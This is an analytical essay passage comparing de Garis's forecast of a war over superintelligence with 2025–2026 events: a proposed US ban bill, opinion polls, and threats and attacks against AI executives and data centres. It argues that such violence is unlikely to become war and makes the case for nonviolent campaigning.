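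In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, as a Terran would want, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for violations, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons. De Garis's angry Terran had promised harsher punishment, either life imprisonment or execution.

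The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This standard is much lower than de Garis's artilect, and some models on sale in 2026 arguably meet it already. People who would support a ban on godlike AI could therefore oppose the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass, although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. In a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, 68% of likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. However, the question did not offer the option of milder rules, which respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred to a ban by a wide margin.

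### A lopsided division

De Garis correctly predicted that the question of whether to build superintelligence would spread beyond researchers and become political. Legislators, bishops and a prince have taken positions on it, in a decade when he expected little more than household robots. He also found his audiences ambivalent, as surveys now show the public to be.

De Garis forecast a war between people who want to build superintelligence and people who oppose it, but American opponents far outnumber supporters. Among people in the Bryson Gillette poll who leaned clearly one way, those who wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed outnumbered those who wanted to go ahead by 64 to 16, or four to one. Before de Garis held any votes on the question, he had expected a ratio of nine to one, which was closer to American opinion than the results of the votes that replaced his guess.

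De Garis rejects an easy Terran victory because he expects the two camps to be about equal in size. With a majority of four to one, opponents of superintelligence in a democracy could vote for a ban without purging anybody. So far they have not won a ban. Many of them would settle for safety standards, and many also want to beat China. Most voters have ranked AI well below the cost of living.

De Garis could answer that a small minority is enough, since the people who want to build superintelligence already have the money, the chips and government protection. A small minority may be enough to build it, but a civil war in every country needs far more people on the weaker side. Where so few people want superintelligence, an angry majority would find hardly any Cosmists among its neighbours. It is more likely to turn on a small number of executives, researchers and data centres, and on the local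 officials who approve the data centres.

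## Threats, sabotage and violence against AI developers

The violence in de Garis's scenario starts on a small scale, when frightened people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and set fire to robot factories. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to do both in one night. Opponents of new technology had attacked its makers long before then, though rarely because they feared superintelligence.

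### Kaczynski, Joy and the Mexican bombers

Between 1978 and 1995, the American mathematician Theodore Kaczynski sent or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people, including the owner of a computer shop, and injured 23. In September 1995 *The Washington Post* printed his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future* because he had promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. His brother recognised the ideas and went to the FBI. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

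Kaczynski wanted a revolution against the whole industrial system, and only a few paragraphs of his essay concern intelligent machines. There he predicts that people will leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Kulveit and colleagues described a similar gradual loss of control thirty years later.

Bill Joy quoted this passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), his *Wired* article against dangerous technologies. He had found it in a book by Kurzweil, which named Kaczynski as the author only on the next page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but still saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski had used the passage's prediction to help justify murder, while Joy wanted to stop the research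 peacefully, with inspections like those for weapons.

On 8 August 2011, a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A group called Individuals Tending toward the Wild claimed the attack. It admired Kaczynski and feared that self-copying nanomachines would consume the living world. De Garis gives his Cosmists roughly the same weapon. Nobody seems to have stood trial for the bombing. The group later claimed other attacks, though some of those claims are doubtful, and it never grew beyond a few small cells.

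### The lockdown of November 2025

Stop AI is a small protest group in San Francisco that blocks the entrances of AI companies. In February 2025 police arrested protesters for locking the front doors of OpenAI's office, according to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a forum post reproducing a *Wired* report. Later that year the group fell out with one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. He allegedly assaulted another leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

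Early on 21 November, Kirchner posted that he no longer belonged to Stop AI. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices the same day, after a warning that he wanted to harm employees and might have tried to get weapons. The company told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with its logo. According to Techdirt, a senior member of OpenAI's security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

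No attack on the offices followed the warning to OpenAI, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. *The Atlantic* concluded that his true intentions were impossible to know, in a passage quoted in *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*. Stop AI said that it had removed him in 2025 and that its leaders were committed to nonviolence in words and actions.

### Two attacks in April 2026

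Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had cleared the way for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. He supported it, but many residents objected over water, electricity and pollution. The shots killed nobody. Police called the attack targeted but had announced no arrest by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian article on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

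Four days after the shooting, at 3:37 a.m., a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. This account of the attacks comes from a sworn statement by FBI agent Alexis Villalobos supporting the charges.

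*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) describes the same motive that de Garis gave his Terrans. Moreno-Gama was allegedly carrying a document that listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors and discussed "our impending extinction". In it he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example if he wanted others to kill. He had also addressed a letter to Altman in case Altman survived.

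Federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. California charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a guard at the house, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty.

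His lawyer, Diamond Ward, blames a mental health crisis and said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). She accuses prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case to please a billionaire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. The FBI calls the attack planned and targeted, which could be true even if he was psychotic, because a person in psychosis can make plans and can take the subject of his delusions from the news. As of late October, no court had decided whether he meant to kill.

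It is also unclear whether he acted alone. Police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). They suspected that she might have helped him, but the call is weak evidence that she did.

Some reports went further than the prosecutors. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* says federal authorities labelled the attack domestic terrorism. The US attorney had said only that he would treat it as terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). CSIS counts both April attacks as terrorism, which it defines as violence by non-state actors who intend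 to kill and to intimidate a wider audience for a political aim. That classification assumes an intent to kill, which Moreno-Gama's lawyer denies. In the Indianapolis case, the only available evidence is the bullets and the note.

PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack on Altman. Moreno-Gama had been active on PauseAI's online forum two years earlier. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

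### Threats, sabotage and mixed motives

Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that he needed to warn someone that one of the company's top executives was "going to be killed". The incident ended without violence or an arrest, according to Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened the children of its employees. He called this punishment for a theft, not for endangering humanity. San Francisco police have dealt with several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and executives across the industry are reconsidering their security.

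In September, protesters ransacked an AI lab and left graffiti in which they urged people to "burn the data centers", Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*. By early that month, people had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, according to the CSIS study. These cameras use AI, but people usually object to them as surveillance. Activists in San Francisco have long stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on them, a tactic that The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, describes as established protest.

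The attack that disrupted the most lives had little to do with superintelligence. In September 2025, arsonists cut off electricity to about 50,000 homes and businesses in south-east Berlin. An anonymous statement claimed the attack and named a nearby technology park as the target. It accused the park's companies, some of them in AI and robotics, of working for the arms industry. In an earlier American case, a man planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia because he hated the government, and a court sentenced him to ten years in 2021. States have done more damage than any of these people, as when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, but as part of an ordinary war, according to Balents (2026) in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*.

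De Garis expected fear of artilects to unite the Terrans. The actual attackers seem to have wanted different things, including lower water use, less surveillance, an end to arms production and the survival of humanity. CSIS found that white supremacists in Michigan and Texas have combined opposition to data centres with antisemitic slogans. It would be hard to unite such people in one movement, let alone an army. Someone who shoots at a councillor over a data centre might be content if the company built it in the next county, while someone who fears extinction would not.

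A lot of anger never turns into violence. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found that explicit and credible threats made up only a small part of what opponents of data centres wrote online.

### Why violent fringes rarely start wars

Researchers have only recently begun to study violence against AI. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that specialists have mainly worried about extremists using AI. *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 article in a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, discusses the Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman together and stresses that no court has established the allegations. Two cases are too few to show a trend, so older campaigns are a better guide to what might follow.

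| Campaign | People killed | Territory or state backing |
|---|---|---|
| Luddites, England, 1811–16 | One mill owner and several rioters | None |
| Anti-abortion attacks, US, since 1977 | 11 | None |
| Red Army Faction, West Germany, 1970–98 | More than 30 | Some shelter in East Germany |
| American Civil War, 1861–65 | 620,000–750,000 | Eleven state governments |

The anti-abortion movement is a good test of de Garis's belief that higher stakes lead to larger wars. Many of its supporters think that abortion has killed tens of millions of children in the United States alone, so for them something close to gigadeath has already happened. The movement has tens of millions of sympathisers, yet in nearly 50 years extremists have murdered 11 people and committed about 240 bombings and arsons, according to the National Abortion Federation, which represents the clinics. Several men carried out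 the murders, and none killed more than three people. The movement won its greatest victory in 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

Animal-rights and environmental extremists have been more active but less deadly. In a 2012 study, Jennifer Carson, Gary LaFree and Laura Dugan counted 1,069 crimes by such extremists in the United States between 1970 and 2007. The attackers almost always targeted property, and many of them believed that killing was wrong.

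The Red Army Faction did what de Garis expects his Terrans to do when it murdered bankers, industrialists and officials in West Germany to try to provoke a revolution. The state responded with more police and tougher laws, most of the public was horrified, and the group disbanded in 1998. Assassinations of business leaders can therefore continue for decades without leading to a war.

Slavery in the United States is the strongest historical precedent for de Garis's forecast, because a moral dispute that had already produced small-scale violence ended in a huge war. In 1859 the abolitionist John Brown and about 20 men seized a federal armoury in Virginia, hoping to start a slave uprising, but soldiers defeated them within two days. The war began a year and a half later, after southern states had left the Union. Brown's raid frightened the South and helped bring on the war, but a war also required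 the governments, taxes, militias and continuous territory that those states had and Brown lacked.

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), James Fearon and David Laitin studied 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and found that poverty, weak governments and terrain where rebels can hide predicted civil war much better than ethnic divisions or grievances did. The countries that build most of the advanced AI are rich and have strong governments. Their Cosmists and Terrans also live in the same cities, often work in the same companies, and have no territory of their own. In the 2008 paper, de Garis avoids this problem by having the Terrans take over a world government, which gives them an army and a territory. He doesn't explain how a movement that relies on arson and assassination would take over a government.

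CSIS gives the African National Congress as an example of a movement that took up arms because its leaders thought peaceful politics had become impossible. South Africa's government banned it in 1960, after police had shot protesters at Sharpeville, and it set up an armed wing the following year. It had mass support, and later bases in neighbouring countries and Soviet weapons. Opponents of AI are in a very different position, partly because peaceful politics is still open to them. New York has suspended construction of very large data centres statewide, and members of Congress have proposed a ban on superintelligence. If such efforts fail for years while AI becomes more frightening, more people may decide that peaceful politics is useless.

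CSIS saw no sign of an organisation behind the April attacks, or of attackers inspiring one another. According to *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (Byman and Margolis, 2026), terrorism in the United States now comes mostly from lone actors and loose networks with niche or mixed ideologies. Such people can kill, but they can't hold territory or recruit an army. If AI helped one of them make a plague, it could cause deaths on the scale de Garis forecast, though this would be mass murder by a few people rather than a war between two halves of humanity.

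### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

After the lockdown at OpenAI, Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* argued that people must confront how abstract fears of a technology become threats against those who build it. To someone who believes a few companies are about to kill everyone, stopping them by force can look like self-defence, which is how de Garis's Terrans justify their purge. One of Stop AI's organisers told *The Atlantic* that Kirchner "had the weight of the world on his shoulders".

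Critics can also point to the Zizians, a small group that grew out of Californian circles concerned about AI. American prosecutors have charged several people linked to the group over killings, including those of a landlord and a border patrol agent in January 2025. But the victims were not AI developers, so these cases provide little evidence about whether warnings put developers in danger.

The October poll by ABC and its partners suggests that about 30% of American adults, or roughly 80 million people, see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction. Prosecutors have accused one person of attacking a developer because of that belief. This is strong evidence that the belief alone hardly ever leads to violence. Altman still has reason to worry, because even one attacker for every ten million people who hold it would mean eight attackers.

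The main campaigners against superintelligence ask for laws and treaties. Yudkowsky has drawn the most criticism, for proposing airstrikes on data centres, but he would have only states carry them out and opposes violence by individuals. Some listeners may miss this distinction, but it matters because an individual who is wrong about the danger has no inspectors, courts or public rules to correct him.

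Violence would also be a poor way to prevent extinction, which gives people who take that risk seriously an especially strong reason to reject it. A company can replace a murdered executive within days, and its competitors would carry on. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them to overthrow a government or drive out an occupier. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Stopping a technology is a different task, but it also depends on winning over officials, employees and voters, and violence tends to repel them.

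Asking people to stop warning about the danger would be a mistake. If it is real, the public needs to know about it, and some of the targets have given warnings themselves. In 2023 Altman and Amodei both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A better rule would be to describe the danger as accurately as possible, including how uncertain it is, and never to suggest that particular people deserve to die. Moreno-Gama's lawyer says his client had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger, according to Newsday (2026). If so, he already knew the case for nonviolence, and better wording by others might not have stopped him.

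CSIS advises the authorities to protect vulnerable people and buildings without treating peaceful opposition as a sign of extremism. If police spied on every member of PauseAI, they would mostly be watching people who want a treaty, and the surveillance might convince a few of them that asking for one is pointless.
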